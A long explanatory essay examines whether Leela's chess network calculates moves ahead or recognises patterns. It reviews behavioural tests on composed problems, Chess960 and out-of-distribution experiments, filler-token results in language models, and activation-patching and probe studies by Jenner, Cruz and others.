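A narrower search fits easily. If the network considered three moves at each turn for five half-moves, it would have 243 lines and about 200 numbers to represent each. With two moves at each turn, even seven half-moves give only 128 lines. The network may also need to store only the few squares that change in each line, rather than the whole board. It can also deal with many replies at once. To recognise a checkmate, for instance, it can check that White attacks every square next to the king and that nothing can capture or block the checking piece.

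Depth limits the length of these lines, but the exact limit is unknown. Fifteen layers would fit seven half-moves if each took two layers, or three if each took four. Three would still be enough to reach the future move that Jenner and colleagues studied most closely. Depth therefore doesn't rule out the most plausible kinds of internal search, which are following one forced line or comparing a few promising ones.

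### Does each candidate need its own circuit?

A conventional program compares several moves by running the same evaluation code on each one. A post on LessWrong credits Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, with the argument that a transformer can't do this at a single token position. Each layer's parameters run only once per position, so they can't evaluate one candidate and then another. To evaluate ten candidates in parallel, the network would need ten copies of the evaluating circuit, each with its own parameters. Training would have to produce all ten, which makes this kind of search an inefficient solution.

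The argument is weaker when the work can spread over many positions, because a transformer applies the same parameters at all of them. In Leela's network, every layer runs the same small sub-network on each of the 64 squares, so one copy of a circuit could evaluate a knight move at g6 and a rook move at h4 at the same time. The policy head encourages this arrangement because it scores each move from the lists for its starting and landing squares. Two moves by different pieces to the same square would still have to share the limited space in that square's list, but the network could partly separate them by using the starting squares.

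The post also describes a small test on the language model GPT-4-turbo. The model was given a list of candidates, each with some digits and a number indicating which digit was its value, and had to name the candidate with the highest value. It did much better when the instructions came before the list, so that it could work out each value as it read that candidate, and it failed when they came afterwards. This is what Roger's argument predicts, but the model also did poorly at looking up even one value when the question came last, so the failure may have had little to do with comparing candidates.

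The searchless chess network by Ruoss and colleagues evaluates each legal move in a separate run, so it avoids the problem for the first move. The problem would still arise within a single run if the network compared the opponent's replies.

Looking further ahead is also harder because each layer has its own parameters. A circuit in the fourth layer that predicts a good reply is not available in the eighth, so a network that needs the same skill for the first and third half-moves has to learn it twice or apply it to both at once. This favours shallow look-ahead and circuits that specialise in common situations. It's a reason to expect something less general than the procedure p.b. calls calculation, but it doesn't rule out search.

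### Why there are no reaction times

The time a human chess player takes over a move is a clue to how they chose it. A player who recaptures a piece instantly but thinks for ten minutes about a sacrifice is probably calculating the sacrifice. Taking longer over longer combinations suggests that the player is working through the moves one by one.

A forward pass gives no such clue, because it takes the same amount of computation for every position. Even if five layers are enough for Leela's network to choose an obvious recapture, the remaining ten still run.

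The closest substitute for a reaction time is the first layer at which the right move ranks highest, which Sandmann and colleagues looked for by applying the policy head to earlier layers. This measure is harder to interpret than a reaction time. The policy head was trained on the final layer, so it may miss a move that an earlier layer represents in another form. A right move that first ranks highest in a late layer could also come from a rule with many exceptions rather than from search.

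Experimenters can instead train networks of different depths and see how many steps each can handle. Sanford and colleagues got a clear result this way because they knew exactly how many hops each problem required. Chess puzzles have no comparable number, because a player who works through a solution of five half-moves takes five steps, while a player who knows the pattern may need only one.

This design has no reaction times, but other neural networks could. The transformers in Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 proofs repeat a block of layers more often when the input is longer. If a chess network's own computations determined how often such a block was repeated, the number of repeats would be something like a thinking time. Much of the argument from fixed depth would also not apply to that network.

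### What more layers did for a chess network

Ruoss and colleagues tested the effect of depth on a small version of their network, with about 9 million parameters. They kept the parameter count constant, so the deeper networks were also narrower. They ran the test partly because a transformer might carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers, in which case more layers would allow a deeper search.

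| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

They conclude that performance rises with depth and levels off at around 16 layers. But the four-layer network solved far fewer puzzles than the two-layer one, and with only one figure for each depth, it's hard to tell whether something went wrong in that training run. The small differences among the three deepest networks may be due to chance, because this test used only 1,000 puzzles.

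We would expect the large gain between four and eight layers if the network needs several layers to look ahead, but pattern recognition also needs depth. A network may first have to detect which pieces attack which squares, then that a pawn cannot recapture because of a pin, and then that a sacrifice works. Each of these facts depends on the one before, and all of them concern the present board.

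The levelling off is just as ambiguous. If every extra layer let the network look further ahead, 32 layers should beat 16, at least on long combinations. But the 32-layer network had less width to hold the lines it was comparing, which may have cancelled any gain from depth. A better test would vary the depth at constant width and compare results on puzzles with short and long solutions.

### Answers without written reasoning

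Language models normally get around the depth limit by writing out their reasoning. Each written token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a result from the last layer can return to the first. To measure what a model can do without written reasoning, researchers ask it to answer immediately.

Some also add filler tokens (words or numbers with no useful content) between the question and the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites early tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it on common question-answering and mathematics problems, but warns that this might not hold for larger models.

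Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, found that filler text greatly improved the most capable models' answers to questions that combine two or three facts, and that repeating the question worked about as well. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4, the filler was a count from 1 to 300. He had earlier reported that both methods improve answers to mathematics problems.

Filler hardly changes the longest chain of steps a model can carry out. The experimenter supplies the filler in advance, so no result from the last layer returns to the first, and information still moves up through the same number of layers. Filler therefore doesn't give a model more time to think in the human sense. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ even if the number of blank tokens grows as a power of the input length.

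Filler adds room to work in parallel. At 300 extra positions, the model can apply the same parameters to different parts of the problem, which eases the shortage that Roger described. Repeating the question also lets the model process every word of the second copy with the whole problem available. In the first copy, it processes the start of the problem without information from the end, because a language model's tokens receive information only from earlier tokens.

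The number of sequential steps in a forward pass seems to have grown much less than models' abilities. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that in models with published parameters, the longest chain of steps a model can compute without writing anything down depends mostly on the number of layers, and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Improvements in answers without written reasoning therefore probably come more from models using their layers better than from having more of them, though the layer counts of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are not public.

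Leela's network gets no filler tokens, but it could use squares that play no part in a combination as working space for calculating that combination. Finding out whether it does would require examining its internals.

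## What did behavioural tests on chess problems show?

Leela's network gives no reaction times, but an experimenter can check whether its two outputs agree. In September 2024, p.b. used this check to test for hidden search. If the network plays the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, its value head should also predict a win, whereas it may give White only a moderate chance if the network plays the move because the position fits a pattern. Unlike p.b.'s earlier proposal to remove a motif from the training data, this test needs no retraining.

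### From 193,704 problems to 1,895

p.b. collected 193,704 chess problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers invent such positions for people to solve. The positions look unlike those in ordinary games, so a network that generalises poorly should have trouble with them, and composers usually try to make the solution hard to guess.

p.b. then removed the "fairy chess" problems, which use made-up rules, and checked the remaining solutions with Stockfish. This left 54,424 problems with normal rules. White moves first and wins in all of them, often by checkmate within a stated number of moves.

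Many of these were still unsuitable because White is overwhelmingly ahead and the difficulty lies in finding the fastest mate. Leela was not trained to prefer a fast win to a slow one, so it might choose a slower winning move and fail the problem. It might also predict a win just because White has so many extra pieces. p.b. therefore kept the 1,895 problems in which only one move wins. Of these, 1,274 are mates in fewer than ten moves.

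A problem counted as solved if the policy head's top-ranked move was the right first move. The network solved slightly more than half of the problems by this standard. Picking at random among 30 legal moves would give about 3%, so the network detects something useful in these positions. p.b. then looked for signs that the network had also found the continuation.

### Longer mates, better results

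People and conventional chess programs find a mate in five harder than a mate in two because they have to look further. p.b. can almost always solve a mate in two but often finds a mate in three much harder. Leela's network, by contrast, found the first move more often overall in longer problems than in shorter ones.

p.b. explains this by the way composers work. In a mate in two, the composer has little room for a surprise except in the first move, while in a longer problem the surprise can come later. A network that relies on patterns would then do worse on short problems because their first moves look less natural.

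This is plausible, but it makes the comparison less informative, because the longer problems need more look-ahead but also have first moves that are easier to guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network can find the first move from patterns alone in 35% of mates in two and 60% of mates in six. Suppose also that look-ahead lets it solve a third of the remaining mates in two and none of the remaining mates in six. It would then solve about 57% of the mates in two and 60% of the mates in six, doing better on the longer problems even though look-ahead accounted for more than a third of its successes on the shorter ones.

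A cleaner comparison would use long and short problems whose first moves are equally surprising. An experimenter could use a much weaker network to measure how natural each first move looks. The experimenter could also run a conventional program limited to three half-moves on the same problems, to see how a shallow search performs as the mates get longer.

The result is evidence against the idea that the network usually solves these problems by calculating every move up to mate. If it did, it should fail more often as the mate gets further away, because it would have more moves to follow. A mate in six, for example, takes eleven half-moves.

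### Winning moves without a predicted win

The network gave White an average winning chance of about 40% on the mates it solved, whatever the length of the problem, and about 30% on those it missed. When a person finds a forced mate, their confidence of winning jumps, and so does a conventional program's evaluation. p.b. found no such jump in the network's predictions, and their spread was similar for solved and unsolved problems.

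Even the ten-point gap may have nothing to do with finding the solution, because solved and unsolved problems may differ in other ways, such as material (the total value of each side's pieces). Among the solved problems, the average predicted chance of winning fell to zero when White was too far behind in material, even though White wins all of these positions by force and the network had picked the winning move. p.b. concludes that the network recognises several motifs that might combine into a strong attack, without working out the winning combination.

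An average of 40% could still hide a minority of problems in which the network did see the win. Suppose it predicts a win with 95% confidence when it has found the mate and with 30% confidence when it has guessed. If it had found the mate in a share s of the solved problems, then

95s + 30(1 − s) = 40

which gives s ≈ 0.15. About one solved mate in seven would then be a real discovery. The similar spread of predictions makes a much larger share unlikely, but a group of this size might be hard to notice. If differences in material explain the whole gap, the share could be zero.

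A low predicted chance of winning also doesn't show that later moves had no influence on the choice. The policy head only has to rank the moves, so a move can come first because every other move loses at once. This is especially likely when White is a queen down and a forcing check is the only move that offers any hope. The value head estimates the chance of winning, and it was trained on games in which the side with far less material nearly always lost. If such positions are won 1% of the time, look-ahead evidence that favours a win by 10 to 1 raises the estimate to only about 9%.

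Jenner and colleagues report that their results on look-ahead also apply to the value output, so on their puzzles, at least, what the network computes about later moves affects its evaluation. This is evidence against another possible excuse, that the value head doesn't receive the information the policy head uses. The policy head reads two squares for each move and the value head reads all 64, so they could depend on different things, but they share the whole body of the network. The link between look-ahead and evaluation may be weaker in composed positions with unusual material, but someone who relies on this excuse would have to show that it is.

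Most tellingly, the network's confidence did not change with the length of the mate. A mate in two takes three half-moves, no more than the knight sacrifice on g6. If the network could reliably check every reply over that length, it should have been more confident about mates in two than about mates in eight. But the knight sacrifice leaves Black only one legal reply, while many composed problems begin with a quiet move that allows a wide choice of replies, and White needs a mate against each. The unchanged confidence is therefore good evidence against a general search through the opponent's replies, even a shallow one, but much weaker evidence against look-ahead along a forced line.

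The value head's evaluation seems to contain useful information that the policy head's first choice does not reflect. Ruoss and colleagues compared the two heads of a Leela network on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. The policy head alone solved 88.6%, and the value head, applied to the position after each legal move, solved 95.9%. For AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which Leela is modelled, the figures were 56.1% and 82.0%. The second method starts one half-move further on, so the comparison doesn't show that the value head looks further ahead. A more detailed version of the test would run the value head again after each move of the solution, to show how close a mate has to be before the network predicts it. If the estimate jumped at the same distance from mate for every motif, that would suggest look-ahead with a fixed reach. If it jumped early for common motifs and late for rare ones, pattern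 recognition would be the better explanation.

### Were the problems too hard?

Jenner replied that many of these problems are probably too hard for Leela to work out, and that it gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural even to a player who has no idea why it wins. If so, one would expect Leela to choose the correct move while predicting a low chance of winning. The result would reflect the choice of problems and wouldn't mean that Leela's moves and evaluations are generally inconsistent.

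His team had filtered its own puzzles with a much weaker network to avoid this. If the weaker network fails a puzzle that Leela solves, the solution is less likely to be obvious.

An invented example shows how much such a filter could matter. Suppose Leela finds the combination in 100 of 1,000 problems and guesses in the other 900, getting half of those right. It then solves 550 problems, but only 18% of them by finding the combination. Suppose the weaker network never finds a combination, but guesses the right move in half of the 100 problems where Leela found the combination and in 90% of the 450 where Leela guessed correctly. Removing the problems that the weaker network solves leaves 50 found combinations and 45 lucky guesses, so found combinations now make up 53% of the total. With the same confidence levels as before (95% for a found combination and 30% for a guess), the average predicted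 chance of winning rises from about 42% to 64%. If Leela never found the combination, the filter should produce no such rise.

p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network but expected an obvious complaint. Having selected problems that transformers are bad at, the experimenter would then report that a bigger transformer was bad at them too.

This complaint is fair if the result is an accuracy score, because removing the problems that one network solves will lower the score of any similar network. It is weaker against the comparison between moves and evaluations, because the filter doesn't require Leela's evaluations to be uncertain on the problems it still solves. The filter could lower those evaluations indirectly, by favouring positions that look bad for White, so an experimenter should compare problems with similar material. With that precaution, Jenner's filter would improve the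 test.

Their views moved closer in later messages, but they did not arrive at a decisive experiment. p.b. considered running the same analysis on another set of puzzles, taken from Lichess games, and Jenner offered to test some predictions if they disagreed about them. p.b. also suggested training Leela further on help mates, problems in which both sides cooperate to get one king mated. A general look-ahead procedure should adapt quickly to this goal, while many patterns about attack and defence would become useless. But p.b. expected the result to be hard to interpret, and Jenner thought Leela would learn help mates faster than an untrained network mainly because of something closer to pattern recognition. Both explanations therefore predict some improvement, and neither p.b. nor Jenner said how much would count as evidence for search.

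### Shuffled starting positions

Composed problems are unfamiliar, but they use the ordinary pieces and rules. The variant Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game, with Black's pieces mirroring White's. The king must start between the rooks, and the bishops must start on squares of opposite colours, which allows 960 starting positions. The rules of play stay essentially the same, but knowledge of standard openings becomes nearly useless.

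Ruoss and colleagues tried this with their smallest main network, with 9 million parameters. Its Lichess rating was 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960, and they concluded that the change was too great for their models to handle. Lichess rates the two variants separately, with different groups of players, so the 515-point difference is only a rough measure of the decline.

The decline shows that the network's skill depends on familiar positions, but it doesn't rule out search. A learned search would have to predict plausible moves and judge the resulting positions, and both learned abilities could fail when the pieces stand on strange squares. A conventional program with a badly trained evaluation would also play poorly, however well it searched.

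Success at Chess960 would also be ambiguous. A knight can attack a king and a queen at once whatever the starting position, so knowledge of that motif is useful there too. Positions also come to resemble those of ordinary chess as the players develop their pieces.

### Positions missing from the training data

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, kept some kinds of position out of their network's training data. They removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions that Ruoss and colleagues had labelled with Stockfish. The removed positions, such as those with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour, can arise only after a pawn has reached the last row and become another piece. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to name Stockfish's best move in one pass. No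 external check stopped it from choosing an illegal move.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | – |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | – |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | – |
| Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | – |
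| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | – |

The two sets of puzzles give the best comparison because puzzles in both usually have only one good move. The network solved almost as many unfamiliar puzzles as familiar ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, chance could plausibly produce a difference of 4 points. The unfamiliar puzzles also had slightly shorter solutions on average (3.4 moves against 3.7), which may have hidden some decline in performance on them.

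The network can therefore apply its tactical knowledge to boards with a combination of pieces absent from its training. Either a network that searches or one that relies on patterns could do this. A third queen in the corner makes a board unfamiliar by Mészáros and colleagues' definition, but it may not affect the mating pattern around the enemy king. A test can separate the two explanations only if the new feature changes the solution, as the bishop on d2 does when it refutes the knight sacrifice.

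The low figures further down the table don't necessarily mean that the network plays badly. In the last set, White has two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights against a lone king, so there are probably many moves that lead to mate. Stockfish prefers the fastest. But the training labels gave every forced mate Stockfish detected a value of 100% and broke ties arbitrarily, so the network had no reason to learn which mate was quickest. The same difficulty led p.b. to discard problems with several winning moves. A 2% match with Stockfish is therefore weak evidence that the network plays badly in such positions, though choosing an illegal move in almost one position out of ten is a clear failure. In the opening positions, several moves are about equally good, and the network's choice was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time in Chess960.

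The network's four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles were all attempts to move a pinned piece, one that cannot move because it shields its own king. One was a queen move that would have mated White if it hadn't exposed Black's king to check. A program that played the move on an internal board and checked whether its king was safe would never make this mistake. The network made no such mistake in the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece, so it usually takes account of pins. Either a rule with a few missing exceptions or an unreliable learned search would explain the errors.

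### Full games in unfamiliar variants

Mészáros and colleagues also entered their network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess. In Chess960 it came fifth, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the opening (the first ten moves) for both sides.

The network showed little sign of this decline on Lichess, where it played a mixture of people and programs. Its rating was 1550 in ordinary chess, better than 48.5% of players, and 1571 in Chess960, better than 42.9%. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish plays both variants by searching, while people rely heavily on patterns and memorised openings, so they also play worse in Chess960. This could also explain part of the large fall that Ruoss and colleagues measured, since more than 95% of their network's games were against other programs.

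If this is right, Chess960 affects the network in somewhat the same way as it affects human players. But humans both recognise patterns and calculate, so we can't tell from this similarity which of these the network does.

A more extreme variant, Horde, gives White 36 pawns and no king. Black wins by capturing every white piece. Against weakened versions of a program adapted to such variants, the network came last, though it won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. These wins are not evidence of a search for the new goal, because capturing undefended pieces is usually a good move in ordinary chess too. The many losses aren't strong evidence against search, because the network received no information that the goal had changed, so even a perfect search would have looked for the wrong result.

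The network was also much weaker than Leela's. It solved 58.8% of familiar puzzles, perhaps partly because it was trained only on best moves. When Ruoss and colleagues compared training methods on small networks, the one trained this way solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the one trained to predict the value of every move. A stronger network might handle unfamiliar positions differently.

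In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues used Chess960 to examine the largest network by Ruoss and colleagues. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal state, to detect six strategic ideas. One was the knight outpost, a square from which enemy pawns cannot drive a knight away. A probe trained on standard positions recognised outposts in those positions with 83.6% accuracy and in Chess960 with 72.4%. Across the six ideas, the most accurate kind of probe was 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate in Chess960.

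Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks abstract understanding. But the probe was also trained on standard positions, so it may have relied on features that accompany outposts only in standard chess. Probes trained on Chess960 did no better on outposts (72.5%), but they had only 240 positions for training and testing combined. The result also has little to do with search, since a network could represent outposts perfectly in every variant without ever considering a future move.

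### How much of Leela's skill does this explain?

p.b. grants that the results on composed problems would also fit a mixture of patterns and occasional look-ahead. To exclude that, p.b. wrote, researchers would need control over the training data or much more powerful ways of interpreting the network. The results had not changed p.b.'s own views much.

p.b.'s main conclusion, that calculation is no substantial part of how the network solves puzzles or predicts results, is nevertheless too strong. For predicted results, the test gives fairly direct evidence, but only about composed positions, where the value head follows the material even when White has a forced win. For puzzles, it shows that the network often finds the right first move without recognising that it wins. The share of problems in which it does more than that could still be 15%, and it could be much higher on the easier puzzles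 that Leela usually solves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* reports that Leela's look-ahead varies greatly with the position, so an average over composed problems is a poor guide to the rest.

The claim could still be true. Jenner wrote, in the discussion of his and his colleagues' forum post, that the mechanisms they found seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal ones. But his puzzles were no more typical of ordinary chess than p.b.'s. To measure how much look-ahead contributes to Leela's skill, an experimenter would have to find where in the network it takes place, disable it without damaging anything else, and see how much worse the network plays in ordinary positions.

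## What did looking inside Leela show?

Since Leela's policy head uses only a move's starting and landing squares, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores information about each future move on that move's own squares. If so, in the knight sacrifice, information about the rook's mate should appear in the list for h4 some layers before the network chooses the knight move to g6. They tested this by altering the list for h4, tracing where its information goes, and training a probe (a small classifier) to read the future move.

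### Choosing the puzzles and altering the boards

Jenner and colleagues used a weak network with only 390,000 parameters to help select their 22,500 Lichess puzzles. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. Two later studies that used the team's code, Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and the one by Sandmann and colleagues, report stricter limits for this filter, 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply.

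The filter favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the unfiltered ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece. Jenner and colleagues found weaker effects where the two squares differ, so their averages describe sacrifices better than other combinations.

Their main method was activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the state from another input to see whether the output depends on that part. For each puzzle they needed a second, almost identical board on which the winning move no longer works. A program made a few hundred variants by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving some other piece to an empty square. It kept variants that pushed Leela's probability for the original move below 10% but hardly lowered the weak network's. From these it chose the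 one that changed the weak network's output least. In the knight sacrifice, the change is on h6, between h4 and the king on h8, and it blocks the rook's check.

Many changes spoil a move for a simple reason, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the landing square, and the weak network helps filter these out. Patching with a board changed in this way would mostly show where Leela stores the simple reason. A change that the weak network fails to detect is more likely to involve whatever lets Leela solve the puzzle.

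### Replacing one square's list

The experimenters ran the network on both boards and saved its internal states. They then ran it on the original board again, but at one layer they replaced one square's list with the same square's list from the altered board, and let the rest of the pass continue normally. If the right move became much less likely, the choice depended on something in that list that differs between the two boards.

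They measured the effect in log odds. If the right move has probability p, its log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Swapping the list for the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered this by 1.88 on average. For a move that starts at 50%, the odds are 1 to 1. A fall of 1.88 multiplies them by e⁻¹·⁸⁸, or about 0.15, so the new probability is

0.15 / (1 + 0.15) ≈ 13%

A move that starts at 90% would fall to about 58% and still rank first, so even an effect this large does not always change the move the network plays.

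For comparison, Jenner and colleagues found the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's landing square. Its effect in the same layer averaged 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. This is a demanding comparison because they picked the worst square after seeing the results, but had named the third move's square in advance.

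The important square changes across the layers. In the early layers it is the altered square, the only place where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers it is the third move's landing square, and in the late layers it is the first move's landing square, because the policy head reads the answer there. For the knight sacrifice, the squares are h6, then h4, then g6.

In puzzles where the opponent's reply has a landing square of its own, patching that square had little effect by comparison. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best defence does not make the first move look worse. The second suggestion is reasonable, since a sacrifice looks better if one overlooks the best answer to it. Still, a procedure that works through the moves in order needs the reply to get from the first move to the third, and the patching results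 show no evidence of that step.

### From h4 back to g6

If the list for h4 affects the choice of the knight move, information from that list must reach g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the outputs of the network's 360 attention heads one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

A head's table of weights has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the example, this entry carries information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

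They then set only this entry to zero, a form of ablation. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together did much less damage. The network has about 1.5 million attention entries for each position, so one is unlikely to matter this much by accident.

In most puzzles, however, the effect was smaller, so the information probably travels by other routes too. In the minority of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, removing the 4,095 other entries did more harm than removing this one, so the head may have a different function there.

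### What a rook on h4 would attack

Some heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues looked at attention tables for random positions and identified 22 heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. These heads could help the network work out what a rook would do on h4 before any rook stands there.

To test this, they blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still use the fact that the rook can reach h4. They used only puzzles whose solution continues after the third half-move, so that the move had further consequences.

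In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same square's connections in the heads for other pieces, or cutting a random square's connections, had little effect. The first control is more informative because it interferes with the same important square. If the network stored only a general positive signal at h4, it should matter less whether a rook head or a bishop head carried that signal from there.

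However, the cut also blocked any information that these heads carried from the third move's square back to the first move's square, g6. Part of the damage may therefore come from losing that information rather than from hiding what the rook would attack.

### Reading the future move

Jenner and colleagues gave their probe the same form as the attention calculation in L12H12. It takes the list for the first move's landing square, h₁, and the list for each candidate square y, hᵧ, and computes

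score(y) = hᵧᵀ Uᵀ V h₁ + c

where training sets the two tables of weights U and V and the number c. The square with the highest score is the prediction for where the third move lands. They trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest.

After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters. A blind guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the input and the choice of puzzles already contain some clues. The gap between 15% and 92% shows that Leela's training made the third move far easier to read from the internal state.

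The random network comparison shows that the probe did not find the third move entirely by itself. It is weaker evidence of look-ahead, because a random network lacks learned chess patterns as well as look-ahead. A more relevant comparison would use a trained network that recognises many patterns but fails these puzzles, such as the weak network used to filter them. If a probe could read the third move from that network almost as well, we could learn little from the 92% about why Leela succeeds.

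### Could a learned pattern leave the same traces?

p.b.'s objection, that a network relying on patterns would also need information about h4, fits most of these results. The list for h4 is a natural place to combine the conditions for the rook's mate, such as whether a rook can reach the square and whether an enemy piece guards it. A network that matches patterns could therefore depend on h4 in the middle layers, use a head to carry information from h4 to g6, and allow a probe to identify h4.

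p.b. concludes that these methods cannot distinguish the two explanations even in principle.

Jenner replied that some of the mechanisms work across a broad range of positions. He pointed mainly to the attention heads and, less confidently, to the probe. The head L12H12 links the landing squares of the first and third moves wherever they are on the board, and one set of probe weights works for many different combinations. Neither result would be likely if Leela had a separate, unrelated circuit for every pattern.

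But the network could detect each pattern separately and still deliver the results through a shared mechanism. Hundreds of detectors could each mark the square that matters for their own pattern, and one head could carry all these marks to the first move's square. Training might well favour this arrangement, since it needs fewer parameters than a separate route for each pattern. p.b. also accepts that the network has general circuits for basic facts, such as which squares a piece can reach. The probe's results on test puzzles don't rule out separate detectors either, because those puzzles come from the same collection as its training puzzles and contain the same motifs.

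The piece-movement heads are harder to reconcile with the objection. The network's choice seems to depend on the lines a rook would attack from h4, although the rook is still on d4, and similar heads exist for bishops and knights. If the network works out what the rook would attack from h4, it is using a computed representation of a future move, which is look-ahead even if it happens only in familiar patterns. p.b.'s claim about what is possible in principle is therefore too strong, because an experiment can test how information about h4 arose, and this one begins to do so.

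A more direct experiment would change the content of the representation instead of deleting it. The experimenter could replace the representation of a rook arriving on h4 with that of a bishop arriving there, and check whether the network's evaluation of the first move changes as it should. Success across many squares and pieces would be hard to explain with a stored list of exceptions. No experiment so far shows whether these shared parts also work together in a combination missing from Leela's training.

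### Longer lines and different kinds of puzzle

Cruz extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh half-moves and sorted the puzzles by where the moves land. Each new landing square gets the next number, starting from 1. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and then the rook lands on h4. In a 122 puzzle, the winner's second move lands where the opponent has just moved, usually to capture.

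Patching the landing square of the fifth move had some effect on the first move's log odds in most types of puzzle with five half-moves. The effect was strong in 11223 puzzles and barely visible in 11233 puzzles. Cruz found a similar pattern for the third move, where the effect was largest in 112 puzzles, smaller in 123 puzzles and smallest in 122 puzzles. For both moves, the effect is largest when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the winner then plays elsewhere.

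The signals were much weaker for the seventh half-move, which is the winner's fourth move. Patching its square had a small effect in most types, and a probe could read it only slightly better from Leela than from a random network. Cruz concludes that this is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The evidence comes from about 2,200 puzzles chosen with a looser filter. The weak network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be obvious, so these puzzles may be easier to guess and their lines less forced.

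The repeated ordering favours a general mechanism, and so does Cruz's finding that L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move's square in some longer puzzles. If the network had learned each three-move trick as a unit, there would be no obvious reason for it to use the same head for the fifth move, or for the same differences between puzzle types to appear two half-moves later.

Other results point towards specialisation:

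- L12H12 has its largest effect in 112 puzzles, and it matters more when the line ends in checkmate.
- Another head, L12H17, does similar work mainly in longer puzzles without checkmate.
- Puzzles in which all the moves land on one square depend more on two heads in layer 11.
- In 122 and 123 puzzles with three half-moves, no single head has a strong effect.

A conventional search applies the same steps whether or not the opponent captures on a particular square, and it treats checkmate as one possible result among others. Leela's look-ahead, if it is look-ahead, seems instead to consist of several mechanisms for common situations. The ordering also has exceptions. For example, L12H12 does not behave as Cruz's hypothesis predicts in 12334 or 12344 puzzles.

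In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square both to the third's and directly to the first's. We would expect the route to the third if the network worked back one step at a time. A network that marks all the important squares of a combination and collects the marks at the first move would use the direct route, whereas a procedure that works back through every position would need it less.

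Using probes, Cruz could decode the opponent's replies (the second and fourth moves) fairly well, although patching their squares had no clear direct effect. The network therefore seems to represent the replies, which removes one argument against look-ahead, but it is unclear whether the network uses them to reach the later moves. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

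### Two good first moves

All of these experiments follow a single line. To look for a comparison between lines, Cruz searched more than 4 million Lichess puzzles for positions where Leela gave each of two first moves at least 30% probability, and each later move in their lines at least 70%. The lines had three half-moves, the main one did not end in checkmate, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only 609 puzzles met all the conditions. For each, Cruz used an altered board that made both first moves worse.

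Patching the landing square of the alternative's third move often made the main first move more likely, and the reverse was also true. Information about later moves in one line therefore affects the choice between the two lines. The samples are small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group that Cruz reports.

This is the closest that published experiments on Leela come to showing search, but much of the effect is automatic. The policy head's probabilities add up to 100%, so anything that lowers one move's score raises the others. Suppose moves A and B have 45% each and all other moves share 10%. If patching reduces B's score by 1, its weight falls from 45 to about 16.6, and A's new probability is

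45 / (45 + 16.6 + 10) ≈ 63%

Move A gains 18 percentage points although nothing about A has changed.

This could still be a simple search. If each score depends on how its line turns out, picking the higher score compares two lines by their outcomes. But the scores could instead measure how well the position matches two learned patterns, and the higher one would be picked in the same way. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to change how good one line's final position is without changing that line's landing squares or typical features.

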